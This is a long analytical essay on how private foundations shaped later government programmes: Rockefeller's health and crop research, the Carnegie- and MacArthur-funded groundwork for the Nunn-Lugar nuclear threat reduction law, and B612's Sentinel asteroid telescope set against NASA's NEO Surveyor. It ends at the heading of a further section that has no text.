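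The Foundation claims a larger part in this history than the evidence supports. It has described the Division as "virtually the only global agency" working on the world's health before the war, which overlooks the League body it was helping to fund. The Foundation's *Celebrating Over 70 years of collaboration* adds that WHO replicated its campaigns, including in the fight against smallpox. But WHO would very probably have existed without Rockefeller, because governments had run an international health office in Paris since before the First World War and wanted a single health agency within the new United Nations. The Foundation's influence is easier to see in its methods and in the people who staffed health ministries.

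### From Mexican wheat to CGIAR

The Foundation's farming work began in 1943 as a joint office with Mexico's agriculture ministry. The Foundation paid for American scientists, and Mexico provided land, buildings and labour. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug joined in 1944 and developed wheat that resisted stem rust, a fungus that had ruined Mexican harvests. He then crossed it with a dwarf strain from Japan. The shorter plants were less likely to fall over when fertiliser made their ears heavy, so farmers could use more fertiliser and harvest more grain.

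By the mid-1950s Mexico was growing enough wheat for its own needs. Around 1960 its government merged the joint office into a national research institute, which put the Mexican part of the work fully under public control.

In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines. Ford paid for most of the buildings, Rockefeller paid for much of the staff and running costs, and the Philippine government provided land. In 1966 IRRI released IR8, a short rice variety that yielded far more than older ones if it had enough water and fertiliser. The same year, the remaining international work in Mexico became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT, from its Spanish name). The two foundations added centres in Nigeria and Colombia in 1967.

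The four centres together cost more than Ford and Rockefeller were willing to pay indefinitely. In April 1969 the two foundations brought the heads of the main aid agencies to Rockefeller's conference centre at Bellagio, in Italy, and more meetings followed. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, took up the idea of a permanent group of donors. In May 1971 the Bank, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) sponsored the founding of the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, now called CGIAR.

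During the 1960s the Ford and Rockefeller foundations paid most of the centres' costs, with some help from American government aid. In 1972, CGIAR's first full year, donors gave about 20 million dollars, of which the two foundations provided a little under half. By the early 1980s donors gave well over 100 million dollars a year, and the foundations' share had fallen to a few percent. The research had also grown several times over, so government money did more than replace private money.

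The centres kept their own boards, staff and research methods, so the main change was who funded them. CGIAR had weaker legal foundations than WHO. It had no treaty and no compulsory dues, and each donor decided every year how much to give and to which centre.

Governments might have paid for crop research without the foundations. The United States was expanding its technical aid to poor countries from 1949, and India had its own research institutes, which tested and adapted the Mexican wheat. But no government had created an international crop centre of this kind before the foundations did, and aid agencies joined after seeing the new wheat and rice in farmers' fields. This sequence fits the argument that foundations discover approaches that governments later adopt.

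### Objections to both programmes

Critics say the health programmes targeted the diseases that were cheapest to treat and ignored the causes of illness. Birn notes that the Foundation avoided controlling diarrhoea through water and sewage systems because these were costly and made poor propaganda. When Mexico's President Lázaro Cárdenas tried in the 1930s to combine health services with land reform and better nutrition, the Rockefeller-style units, which focused narrowly on particular diseases, frustrated the attempt. WHO inherited this narrow focus. It gave up on eradicating malaria worldwide in 1969, and in 1978 sponsored a conference at Alma-Ata, in the Soviet Union, that shifted attention to basic health care for everyone.

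Defenders can point out that the Foundation meant its hookworm campaigns to lead to general health departments, and that in Mexico they did. *Neglected Tropical Diseases and the Millennium Development Goals* cites the schooling and income gains in the American South in a reply to critics of such campaigns. WHO's smallpox campaign is an even stronger example, since it ended natural transmission in 1977. But smallpox had an effective vaccine and no animal host. Malaria had no vaccine and hookworm spreads through bad sanitation, so a short campaign was much less likely to eradicate either disease.

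The new wheat and rice, whose spread became known as the Green Revolution, were criticised for favouring larger farmers. The crops grew best with irrigation and fertiliser, which larger farmers could get more easily, along with the credit to pay for them. Dry regions gained less, and much of Africa gained little in the early decades. In the Indian state of Punjab, farmers pumped out groundwater faster than rain replaced it. In many places, a few new varieties displaced a wide range of local ones.

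Supporters reply that small farmers adopted the seeds too, usually a few years later, and that cheaper grain helped poor people who had to buy their food. Higher yields also reduced the need to clear new farmland. Supporters blame the depletion of groundwater on governments that gave farmers nearly free electricity for their pumps. This is only a partial defence, because the breeders knew their varieties needed plenty of water and fertiliser.

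### Private money returns

Governments did not keep up all the work they had taken over. WHO's childhood vaccination programme ran short of money in its early years, and in 1984 the Rockefeller Foundation held a meeting at Bellagio that led to hundreds of millions of dollars in new funding. By 1990 donors had tired of the programme. Another Bellagio meeting in 1999, which the Gates Foundation attended, led to the vaccine alliance Gavi, which began work in 2000.

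The Gates Foundation then became one of WHO's largest donors. WHO's member governments kept their compulsory dues low for decades, and by the early 2020s the dues covered less than a fifth of its income. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, usually for purposes the donors chose. Over 2022 and 2023, the Gates Foundation gave about $830 million, roughly a tenth of WHO's income, and the United States gave about $1.28 billion.

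In January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In May 2025 WHO's members approved a core budget of 4.2 billion dollars for 2026 and 2027, down from a proposed 5.3 billion, and agreed to raise their dues by 20 percent. A Gates contribution of the same size would now be a larger share of WHO's budget, but still well below the share of the League's health budget that Rockefeller once paid. Much of the Gates money goes to polio eradication, where WHO depends on it far more heavily.

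CGIAR is more exposed than WHO because it has no membership dues to raise. The American government, one of its largest funders, closed its main aid agency in 2025. The Gates Foundation, which had already become another of the largest, announced in May 2025 that it would spend its remaining money and close by the end of 2045. The Rockefeller Foundation has not returned on anything near its old scale. OECD's *Rockefeller Foundation* shows that it gave the entire United Nations system 2.4 million dollars in 2021.

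## Carnegie, MacArthur and the Nunn-Lugar programme, 1983 to the 2010s

In late 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had about 27,000 nuclear weapons. Most were in Russia, but thousands were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which were about to become separate countries. That November the US Congress agreed to use defence money to help the Soviets guard and destroy these weapons. The programme's official name became Cooperative Threat Reduction, but most people call it Nunn-Lugar after its Senate sponsors, Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana.

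Foundations paid for research and meetings over the previous eight years, and the state adopted an idea that came partly out of that work. The foundations did not dismantle any weapons themselves.

### The danger in 1991

For over forty years, Soviet procedures and technical locks had prevented anyone from seizing or using a weapon without permission. Lugar warned the Senate that these safeguards offered no guarantee in a country heading for widespread disorder. The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) includes signs of that disorder. Some Soviet army units were short of food, and the Defence Ministry in Moscow had just publicly complained that people were stealing military equipment. Thousands of weapons scientists might soon be out of work and open to offers from abroad.

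The smaller, short-range weapons worried Lugar most, because there were so many of them and the Soviet army kept them in more places. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already promised to destroy most of them. His promises and the cuts under a new arms treaty together covered about 15,000 weapons, more than half the arsenal. But one of his aides told American officials that the Soviet military would need 40 years to dismantle the arsenal with its existing facilities.

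### The grants that came first

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation set up by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, began a grant programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983. David Hamburg, a psychiatrist, had become the foundation's president the year before. According to the foundation's *Investments in Nuclear Security*, the programme funded arms control research, contacts between American and Soviet experts, and stronger American institutions in the field.

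Benjamin Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), a review of the evidence on the foundations' role, quotes participants and later researchers whose accounts show how much other foundations contributed. Between December 1984 and December 1989, the MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The last was worth $5 million over five years. The smaller W. Alton Jones Foundation joined Carnegie and MacArthur in supporting a group of American and Soviet scientists who developed disarmament options for Gorbachev.

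The idea of "cooperative security" came out of this work. Its supporters held that the two countries could become safer by jointly securing and reducing their weapons in ways each could check. The main figures were John Steinbruner at Brookings, Ashton Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford. Their institutions formed a research consortium with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation.

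The foundations also paid for such experts to meet politicians. Carnegie and W. Alton Jones funded a series of dinners in Washington, and Carnegie and MacArthur supported week-long seminars for members of Congress run by the Aspen Institute. Carter and Perry recalled that they had often met Nunn and Lugar at meetings Carnegie sponsored. Hamburg recalled serving with Perry, Steinbruner and the two senators on a five-member steering committee on the spread of nuclear weapons.

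In 1991 Carter and his Harvard colleagues wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how control over the arsenal might fail during a revolution, a secession or a general breakdown of order. It recommended an American programme to assist whatever states emerged. Carnegie traces the study to a task force it funded through Brookings. Soskis also credits MacArthur's money, and leaves open whether the universities would have paid for some of the research themselves.

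### November 1991

Nunn was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest shortly after hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. A participant invited him on to Moscow, where he met Gorbachev and came away convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under control. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, was meanwhile proposing a billion dollars of humanitarian aid. The two men merged their plans into an amendment to the annual defence bill. The main events after that were these:

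- Around 24 October, Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its weapons. He asked them for help.
- On 13 November, Nunn and Aspin withdrew their amendment. The White House had given it little support, and many members of Congress feared a vote for foreign aid during a recession.
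- On 19 November, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented the Harvard study, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a new bill.
- On 21 November, Nunn and Lugar invited 16 senators to breakfast, where Carter repeated his briefing. The two sponsors published an article in the Washington Post the next day.
- On 25 November, the Senate passed the Nunn-Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8. The House followed within days.
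- On 12 December, President George H. W. Bush signed it into law. The Soviet Union ceased to exist two weeks later.

Participants disagree about some of these details. Carter and Perry's book dates the Senate vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving Day. The Congressional Record prints the roll call under Monday 25 November, and the Senate's own list of votes gives the same date and count. The Record also supports the date of the breakfast, since Lugar told the Senate that Monday that it had taken place "last Thursday morning".

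Accounts differ on where the first briefing took place. Carter and Perry say that Hamburg invited them to Nunn's office, though they later describe the drafting as happening in Lugar's. Nunn and Lugar, in their own article, place the briefing in Lugar's office, as does Richard Combs, one of the aides who helped draft the bill. Lugar's office is therefore more likely.

### From the vote to the money

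The amendment authorised the president to move up to 500 million dollars from existing Pentagon accounts, about one-sixth of 1 percent of the defence budget, but only if an appropriations act also allowed it. Robert Byrd, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, pointed out that only one suitable spending bill remained before Congress went home. He did not want two months to pass with nothing done "for lack of an appropriation". The Senate agreed to add his non-binding request that the negotiators on that bill consider including the money.

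Congress provided the money but cut the sum. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the final figure at $400 million for the 1992 fiscal year. The law did not require the president to spend any of it, and before he could, he had to certify that each recipient was committed to six conditions, such as paying a substantial share of the cost and letting Americans verify the destruction of the weapons. Joe Biden, then a senator, supported the bill but thought the conditions illogical, because destroying the weapons served American interests whatever else the recipient did.

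Spending began slowly. For the first two years the Pentagon had to take the money from accounts planned for other uses, and some of its authority to do so lapsed before it could act. The programme had begun as an emergency measure, but it received its own appropriation from the 1994 fiscal year, and Congress then gave it roughly 300 to 500 million dollars in most years for two decades.

### What changed in twelve days

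The best evidence that the foundations mattered is the contrast between the two amendments. The first collapsed on 13 November, and the second passed by a huge margin twelve days later, after Carter's briefings. Soskis calls the failed attempt a kind of scientific "control", but it is a rough one because several other things also changed in those twelve days.

| | Nunn-Aspin, withdrawn 13 November | Nunn-Lugar, passed 25 November |
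| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum sum | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Humanitarian aid | Included | Left to a separate vote |
| Help for Soviet officers and arms factories | Included | Removed |
| Leading Republican sponsor | None | Lugar |
| White House | Little support | No stated opposition |
| Nunn's backing | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet requests for help | Yes | Yes |
| Carter's briefing to senators | Not yet | 19 and 21 November |

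Neither Nunn's support nor Mikhailov's appeal can alone explain the reversal, because Nunn wanted a bill throughout and Mikhailov had made his appeal three weeks before the first amendment failed. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of Carter's briefing from that of the smaller sum, the narrower purpose or the Republican sponsor. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* credits a truce between the parties, who agreed to stop fighting over the issue for reasons of national security. Later the same day, senators voted 87 to 7 for a $200 million airlift of food and medicine, so opposition to humanitarian aid had also faded, which a briefing on nuclear weapons does not obviously explain.

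Some of these changes may themselves have come from the briefing. Combs writes that Carter impressed Lugar, who then agreed to revive the main parts of the earlier plan. Lugar himself says he had been following the issue and approached Nunn to offer help. Carter and Perry also admit that when they arrived, the senators and their aides were already working on a similar scheme.

The contrast also does not show how many votes changed. Soskis refers to senators who had voted against Nunn-Aspin and later switched, but its sponsors withdrew it during negotiations between the two chambers, so there seems to be no roll call to compare with the 86 votes for Nunn-Lugar. Nunn and Lugar nevertheless called the shift the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had ever seen. Carter and Perry add that loose weapons were not the only concern at the breakfast, where senators traded favours and Nunn swore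 Carter to secrecy about it.

### What the study contributed to the law

The bill's wording allows a more direct test of the study's influence. Nunn told the Senate that the Harvard researchers had found three dangers: the weapons might end up under new authorities that could not keep them safe; somebody might seize, steal, sell or use one; and weapons or their parts might leave Soviet territory and spread around the world. The bill's opening findings list the same three dangers in the same order and almost the same words.

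The Harvard study supplied much of the argument for the new bill, but most of the help it authorised was already in the earlier Nunn-Aspin bill. The new bill allowed the United States to help destroy, transport, store and safeguard weapons. According to a 2010 case study from the American National Defense University, Nunn-Aspin had already offered help with transporting, storing and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons.

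The Senate also influenced the research at Harvard. A former member of Carter's centre told the political scientist Sara Kutchesfahani that Nunn's interest had sped up the research and sharpened its focus. He thought Congress might have had nothing to put into its response without the study, but that the researchers needed Nunn, Lugar and Aspin to turn their ideas into law.

The senators' own concern is hard to treat as evidence against the foundations' influence. Nunn was worried before he saw the study, in large part because of his trip to Moscow. But he had spent years at meetings that foundations paid for, and even the Budapest conference was organised by an institute whose congressional seminars they supported. Nunn had his own staff and a powerful committee, so he would surely have known about the problem without the foundations, though it is less clear that he would have had the same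 solution ready.

### The Soviet request

Other evidence suggests that the Soviet visitors deserve more of the credit. Four of them came to Washington between late October and mid-November 1991: Mikhailov, Gorbachev's adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev, and the defence analysts Sergey Rogov and Andrey Kokoshin. During the debate on 25 November, the Republican senator Ted Stevens said that the visiting Soviet scientists had made a "very, very compelling case" and that he had told the administration about them. Lugar, writing in 1999, also stressed the warnings from Russian leaders.

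Kutchesfahani argues in her 2010 doctoral thesis that an "epistemic community" produced the law, meaning a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and whose knowledge officials rely on when they are uncertain. The community included Soviet analysts as well as the Americans Carter, Perry and Steinbruner. They first framed the weapons as a threat to American security, then spread this view through meetings. Hamburg connected them with Nunn and Lugar, who took their proposals to Congress. One of Kutchesfahani's interviewees called Hamburg the "principal instigator" of the November meeting.

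Her account fits the sequence of events and explains why the years of meetings mattered. It is harder to use it to test causation, since nearly every successful law has some network of experts behind it. Soskis also rejects her claim that the Soviet visitors persuaded Nunn and Lugar to present the bill as a national security measure rather than aid, pointing out that American researchers had been making the same argument.

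The US government's nuclear weapons laboratories also paid for some early contacts with their Soviet and Russian counterparts from their own budgets. Much of this work took place after the Act passed, so it is weak evidence of how the Act came about. But it suggests that scientists on the two sides would have found ways to cooperate without foundation grants.

### Speed as the main effect

Soskis separates three kinds of impact. The foundations produced knowledge by paying for studies such as *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. They spread that knowledge, most visibly when Hamburg brought Carter to the senators. They also built a field over more than a decade by supporting the institutions and people who worked on arms control. Soskis finds the field-building the least well documented of the three, though the other two depended on it. In November 1991 there was no time to start a research programme,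 and Hamburg could hardly have arranged a useful briefing if nobody had already done the research.

He concludes that Nunn might well have passed a similar law without the foundations, but almost certainly more slowly. Congress was about to adjourn until January, and Nunn told Byrd that he did not know whether the same things would be possible in February or March. A failure in November would therefore have delayed the law by at least two months, during which the Soviet Union broke up. The delay could have been much longer if the 1992 election had made aid to Moscow even less popular.

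The Pentagon's slow start reduces the value of this gain. A law that passes two months sooner does not secure weapons two months sooner if officials then spend a year negotiating agreements and looking for money. Still, officials could begin those negotiations earlier, and leaders in the new states knew from their first weeks in power that American help was available. Soskis's conclusion is convincing for the law itself, but it is less certain how much sooner the weapons were secured as a result.

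The foundations also influenced what happened after the vote. In March 1992 Carnegie paid for a trip to Russia and Ukraine by Nunn, Lugar, two other senators, Hamburg, Carter and Perry. The senators then persuaded Congress to let the programme fund converting arms factories, cleaning up military sites and housing former missile officers. Most of these activities had been in the failed Nunn-Aspin amendment.

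Several of the researchers later ran the programme they had argued for. Carter became an assistant secretary of defence responsible for it in 1993, and Perry became secretary of defence the next year. Laura Holgate, Carter's former assistant at Harvard, later ran threat reduction at the Pentagon, as the U.S. Department of Defense noted when it gave her an award for her part in the programme. Foundations had paid for these people's work before the government had such a programme, so the Pentagon did not have to find and train experts from scratch.

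### Cato's criticism

By the mid-1990s the programme had serious critics. The Cato Institute argued that an emergency measure had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy that had achieved very little. It saw no connection between the houses the programme was building for retired Russian officers and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It also argued that the money could do harm, because Russia could spend what it saved on new weapons or on its war in Chechnya. Cato wanted Congress to stop the funding.

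The programme eliminated many weapons, contrary to the charge that it destroyed little. In 1994 an American team removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 bombs by Carnegie's estimate. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. By December 2009, by Lugar's count, the programme had eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 32 nuclear submarines.

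Gloria Duffy, who helped to run the programme in the 1990s, gave later totals in an article for the Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum that she heads. She counted 2,650 missiles and bombers and more than 11,000 warheads eliminated, at a cost of over 15 billion dollars across all American agencies. Her warhead total includes some that the programme only helped to eliminate, and both she and Lugar had reasons to present the programme favourably.

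These totals also overstate the programme's effect, because treaties and Gorbachev's promises already committed Moscow to destroying thousands of weapons. The aide's estimate of 40 years suggests American money mostly made this happen sooner, though he was speaking for a government that wanted help. If he was roughly right, the state programme, like the philanthropy before it, sped up something others already intended to do.

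Cato had a stronger case against the extra projects. From the 1997 fiscal year, Congress barred the programme from paying for housing, environmental clean-up or job retraining. The programme's narrower spending then resembled the bill the Senate had passed in 1991 more than the version that followed the Carnegie trip.

The argument about Russia's savings is harder to settle, and it follows the same logic as crowding out. If Moscow would have paid to destroy a submarine itself, American money freed the same amount for its army, but it saved nothing if it would otherwise have left the submarine to rust at the dock. Russia was so short of money in the 1990s that it probably would not have paid for most of the dismantling itself, though it became more likely to do so as its economy recovered after 2000.

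Critics later objected that Ukraine made itself vulnerable by giving up its nuclear weapons. In 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Bill Clinton said he felt terrible about having persuaded Ukraine to give them up. Others reply that Ukraine could not afford to maintain an ageing arsenal of nearly 1,700 weapons and that keeping it might have led to conflict with Russia sooner. Nunn-Lugar was also only one part of the decision, since it paid for the removal after diplomats had negotiated it.

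### The end of most work in Russia

The programme depended on Russia's consent as well as on votes in Congress. It operated there under a 1992 agreement that Moscow let expire in June 2013. By then Russia was richer and less willing to have American contractors at its military sites. The narrower arrangement that replaced the agreement ended the Pentagon's work on Russian missiles and chemical weapons but allowed some cooperation on protecting nuclear material. Relations collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and that December Moscow told American officials it would refuse most of the remaining help.

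The Pentagon kept the programme, which had already expanded to cover other countries and dangerous diseases, and later used it to support work on Ebola and COVID-19. Private funders had also continued to support nuclear work, partly through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-founded in 2001, although MacArthur later withdrew from the field.

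## The B612 Foundation, Sentinel and NASA's asteroid telescope, 2002 to 2026

NASA was already looking for dangerous asteroids when a group of astronauts and scientists set up the B612 Foundation in 2002. The foundation's influence is harder to establish than Rockefeller's in crop research, because the government might have built a space telescope even if no charity had asked for one.

### A legal duty without the money

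In the 1990s Congress pressed NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, and one that size could cause damage worldwide. Congress acted in 1994 according to a letter from four senators released by Senator Kelly's office (2025), but in 1995 according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. NASA formally adopted the goal in 1998 and eventually met it.

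In 2005 Congress set a much harder target in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. There are about 25,000 of these objects, and any one of them could devastate a region if it hit Earth.

Congress did not provide enough money to meet this target. NASA's Inspector General, quoted in *NASA Cancels B612 Sentinel Agreement and Then Picks JPL NEOCam* (Cowing, 2015), reported that the budget for finding these objects rose from 4 million dollars in 2009 to 40 million in 2014, but that NASA had found only about 10 percent of them by then. By 2025, five years after the deadline, it had found 44 percent.

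### Why B612 chose an infrared telescope near Venus

The foundation is named after the asteroid where the hero of *The Little Prince* lives. Rusty Schweickart, who flew on Apollo 9, co-founded it and led it for its first ten years. It first studied how to deflect asteroids. One idea was the gravity tractor, a spacecraft that would fly beside an asteroid for years and pull it slightly off course with its own weak gravity.

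By 2012 the foundation's leaders had decided that finding asteroids was more urgent than deflecting them, since nobody can deflect an asteroid they don't know about. In June that year the foundation announced Sentinel, a space telescope that donors would pay for. The Space Review's *A private effort to watch the skies* describes a plan to send the spacecraft past Venus into a similar orbit, where its 50-centimetre telescope would scan half the sky every 26 days. Over five and a half years it would find about half a million objects, including 90 percent of those larger than 140 metres.

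Sentinel was to detect asteroids by their heat because visible light is a poor guide to their size. An asteroid 140 metres across that reflects 20 percent of the sunlight falling on it looks as bright as one 280 metres across that reflects 5 percent, because the larger one has four times the area but reflects a quarter as much light from each square metre. The larger one has eight times the volume, so at the same speed and density it would hit with about eight times the energy.

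An infrared telescope can tell them apart. The small asteroid absorbs 80 percent of the sunlight and the large one 95 percent, and both radiate the energy as heat. Because the large one also has four times the area, it radiates almost five times as much. Infrared also reveals very dark asteroids that a telescope on the ground might miss.

The orbit would also deal with the Sun's glare. Telescopes on the ground search at night, facing away from the Sun, so they rarely see asteroids that spend most of their time between Earth and the Sun. From Venus's distance, Sentinel could keep the Sun behind it and look outwards across Earth's orbit. It would also circle the Sun faster than Earth does, and so see regions that Earth would not face for months. The drawback was that Sentinel would sometimes be more than 250 million kilometres from Earth, which would limit how much data it could send home.

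This design predated Sentinel. In a March 2007 report to Congress, NASA estimated that a half-metre infrared telescope in a Venus-like orbit could find 89 percent of the target objects by 2020 if it was in space by 2013. Ball Aerospace, which B612 later chose to build Sentinel, pitched a similar mission to a National Research Council committee in 2009. Harold Reitsema, the Ball executive who gave that presentation, later became Sentinel's mission director.

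The 2007 report also estimated that ground-based telescopes could find 83 percent of the objects by 2020. That forecast was far too high, so the case for a space telescope was stronger than it had seemed in 2007.

### Raising 450 million dollars

Sentinel's novelty was its private funding. Schweickart argued that government budgets were too tight for NASA to start such a project, and that a private one would be quicker and cheaper. Ed Lu, the foundation's chief executive and a former shuttle astronaut, said it would raise the money as museums and universities do for new buildings. He expected Sentinel to cost less than the San Francisco museum where he was speaking, which had cost 500 million dollars.

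Sentinel's estimated cost was $450 million, although Ball had priced its similar mission at $600 million three years earlier. According to Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*, the foundation needed $30 to $40 million a year to keep the project on schedule. Even at that rate, raising the full sum would have taken more than eleven years, so donors would have had to give much more as the launch approached.

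Donors gave B612 very little of the money Sentinel needed. SpaceNews found from tax filings that B612's revenue was about $1.2 million in 2012 and a little over $1.6 million in 2013, or about a twentieth of what Sentinel needed each year. B612 spent most of the 2013 money on salaries, consultants and other expenses, and ended the year with less than $1 million in total assets.

The Allen Telescope Array, a radio telescope in California, had already shown the risk of relying on donors to finish a telescope. It was planned to have 350 dishes and search for signals from alien civilisations. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for the first part, but few other large donors followed, and in 2012 it had 42 dishes. Unlike a space telescope, the array could still do some astronomy when only partly built.

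B612 also had an agreement with NASA. NASA promised technical advice and the use of its Deep Space Network, the large antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft, and B612 would share Sentinel's data in return. Neither side would pay the other, though Scientific American valued NASA's help at roughly 30 million dollars.

According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft*, B612 was to start its contract with Ball in November 2012, complete design reviews in October 2013 and October 2014, and launch in December 2016. Lu signed the agreement on 19 June 2012, but when the foundation announced Sentinel later that month, it was already talking about a launch in 2017 or 2018.

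In July 2014 the head of NASA's asteroid programme, Lindley Johnson, said B612 had met none of the milestones. On 13 August 2015 NASA gave notice that it was ending the agreement. Its spokesman said that B612 had not begun developing the spacecraft and that NASA could no longer afford to reserve money for its part. By then NASA had spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time. The foundation said it would carry on, but it later dropped Sentinel.

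### From NEOCam to NEO Surveyor

NASA had its own candidate, an infrared telescope called NEOCam, which was older than Sentinel. Amy Mainzer, an astronomer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), led the proposal. JPL had entered it in 2006 and 2010 in Discovery, a competition in which scientists propose relatively cheap planetary missions, but NASA had chosen other missions both times.

On 30 September 2015, seven weeks after giving B612 notice, NASA named NEOCam as one of five Discovery finalists. Each received 3 million dollars for a design study. Cowing found the timing suspicious and wrote that people at JPL had been urging NASA to drop Sentinel, though he did not name a source. The planetary scientist Hap McSween connected the two events more simply. He thought Sentinel's failure had shown that NASA would have to pay for such a telescope itself.

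Mark Sykes, a member of the NEOCam team, went further and said that "the promise of something for free" had kept NASA from investing. Sykes had a stake in this argument, which applies the free-riding theory to asteroids. The dates only partly support it. NASA had twice passed over NEOCam before Sentinel existed, and after Sentinel lost its agreement in 2015, NASA took another seven years to commit to building a telescope. Sentinel's promise could explain at most three years of delay, from 2012 to 2015, out of the seventeen between the 2005 law and that commitment.

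In January 2017 NASA chose two other missions from the five finalists but funded further study of NEOCam. NEOCam was at a disadvantage partly because the competition rewarded new science, while its main purpose was to make a complete list of hazards. In 2019 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, recommended a space-based infrared telescope to find near-Earth objects. Later that year NASA announced that it would develop one outside the competition, and NEOCam became NEO Surveyor.

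The delays continued. *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission* (Dreier, 2020) reports that NASA postponed a routine decision to move to the next design phase, partly to see how COVID-19 had affected its budget. By then the mission had spent more than five years in the first phase, longer than almost any other mission. NASA approved the next phase in 2021. In 2022 it proposed cutting the mission's budget sharply and moved the launch from 2026 to 2028.

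NASA finally committed to building its asteroid telescope in late 2022, setting a development cost of $1.2 billion and promising to be ready to launch by June 2028. The telescope is similar in size to Sentinel's and will also use infrared, but it will stay much closer to Earth.

| | Sentinel | NEO Surveyor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of money | Donors | NASA |
| Cost | $450 million (estimate) | $1.2 billion (development) |
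| Telescope | 50 cm, infrared | 50 cm, infrared |
| Position | Orbit near that of Venus | 1.5 million km from Earth, towards the Sun |
| Launch | Planned for 2017 or 2018 | Planned for September 2027 |

NEO Surveyor will cost well over twice what B612 estimated for Sentinel. A charity might have built the telescope more cheaply, as Schweickart argued, or B612's estimate might have been too low. Nobody found out which, because B612 never began building.

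The mission is now slightly ahead of its official schedule. It passed its final design review in February 2025, and a fire near JPL that January delayed it by only a month. According to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*, the six-metre shade that keeps the telescope cool arrived early, in May 2026. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives the planned launch as September 2027, nine months before NASA's deadline.

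Mainzer told Congress in 2025 that NEO Surveyor would make the survey 90 percent complete within 10 to 12 years of starting work. That would be in the late 2030s, nearly two decades after the deadline in the 2005 law. NASA expects to need at least 30 years to reach that level without the telescope.

### The budget for 2027

NEO Surveyor now accounts for most of what NASA spends on asteroids. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested 304.2 million dollars for planetary defence, including 266.3 million for the telescope. The remaining 38 million or so is close to NASA's entire asteroid budget in 2014, without adjusting for inflation. Congress then gave NEO Surveyor 300 million dollars for fiscal year 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

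The White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46 percent for 2027. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counts 53 missions that would probably end. NEO Surveyor is not among them, and he groups it with two other missions that are nearing launch and would keep their funding.

Congress has not settled the final amount. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved at least 283.7 million dollars for the telescope in May 2026. The committee would spend 6 billion dollars on NASA science as a whole. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Senate's version would spend 7.43 billion.

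Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House was preparing for another stopgap funding bill, which would run from the December deadline to 31 March. This should do little harm to NEO Surveyor, which is already in the budget. Its $300 million for 2026 was more than the House committee has offered for 2027.

### What B612 contributed

B612 provided neither the design nor the money for NEO Surveyor. JPL proposed the telescope six years before Sentinel, and NASA had already explained in its 2007 report why an infrared telescope would help. The case is only a loose example of a state building its own version of charitable work, because donors never paid for a telescope that NASA could copy.

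The foundation did bring attention to the problem. Former astronauts who warn about asteroids get press coverage and hearings, and in 2012 they were promoting a dedicated telescope when NASA had no firm plan to build one. Cowing credits the Sentinel team with pushing the idea first. When a reader objected that NEOCam was older, he replied that he meant the private funding and public participation.

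It is hard to show that this attention changed what NASA did. NASA's asteroid budget began its tenfold rise in 2009, three years before Sentinel. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring many people and publicising the danger more than any charity had. The Planetary Society, a membership organisation, also lobbied for the telescope. Monitoring asteroids was popular too, and in a 2023 Pew survey 60 percent of Americans said it should be a top priority for NASA, more than for any other task on the list.

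No event comparable to Carter's 1991 briefing of senators connects B612 to a particular vote or budget decision. Even without the foundation, NASA would very probably be building an infrared telescope on about the same schedule.

B612's failure may also have been useful because it showed that donors would not pay for an infrared telescope, which everyone already expected to work. After 2015, nobody in NASA or Congress could reasonably wait for a private telescope or use Sentinel as an excuse for delay, if anyone had been doing so.

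### The mirrors of the Rubin Observatory

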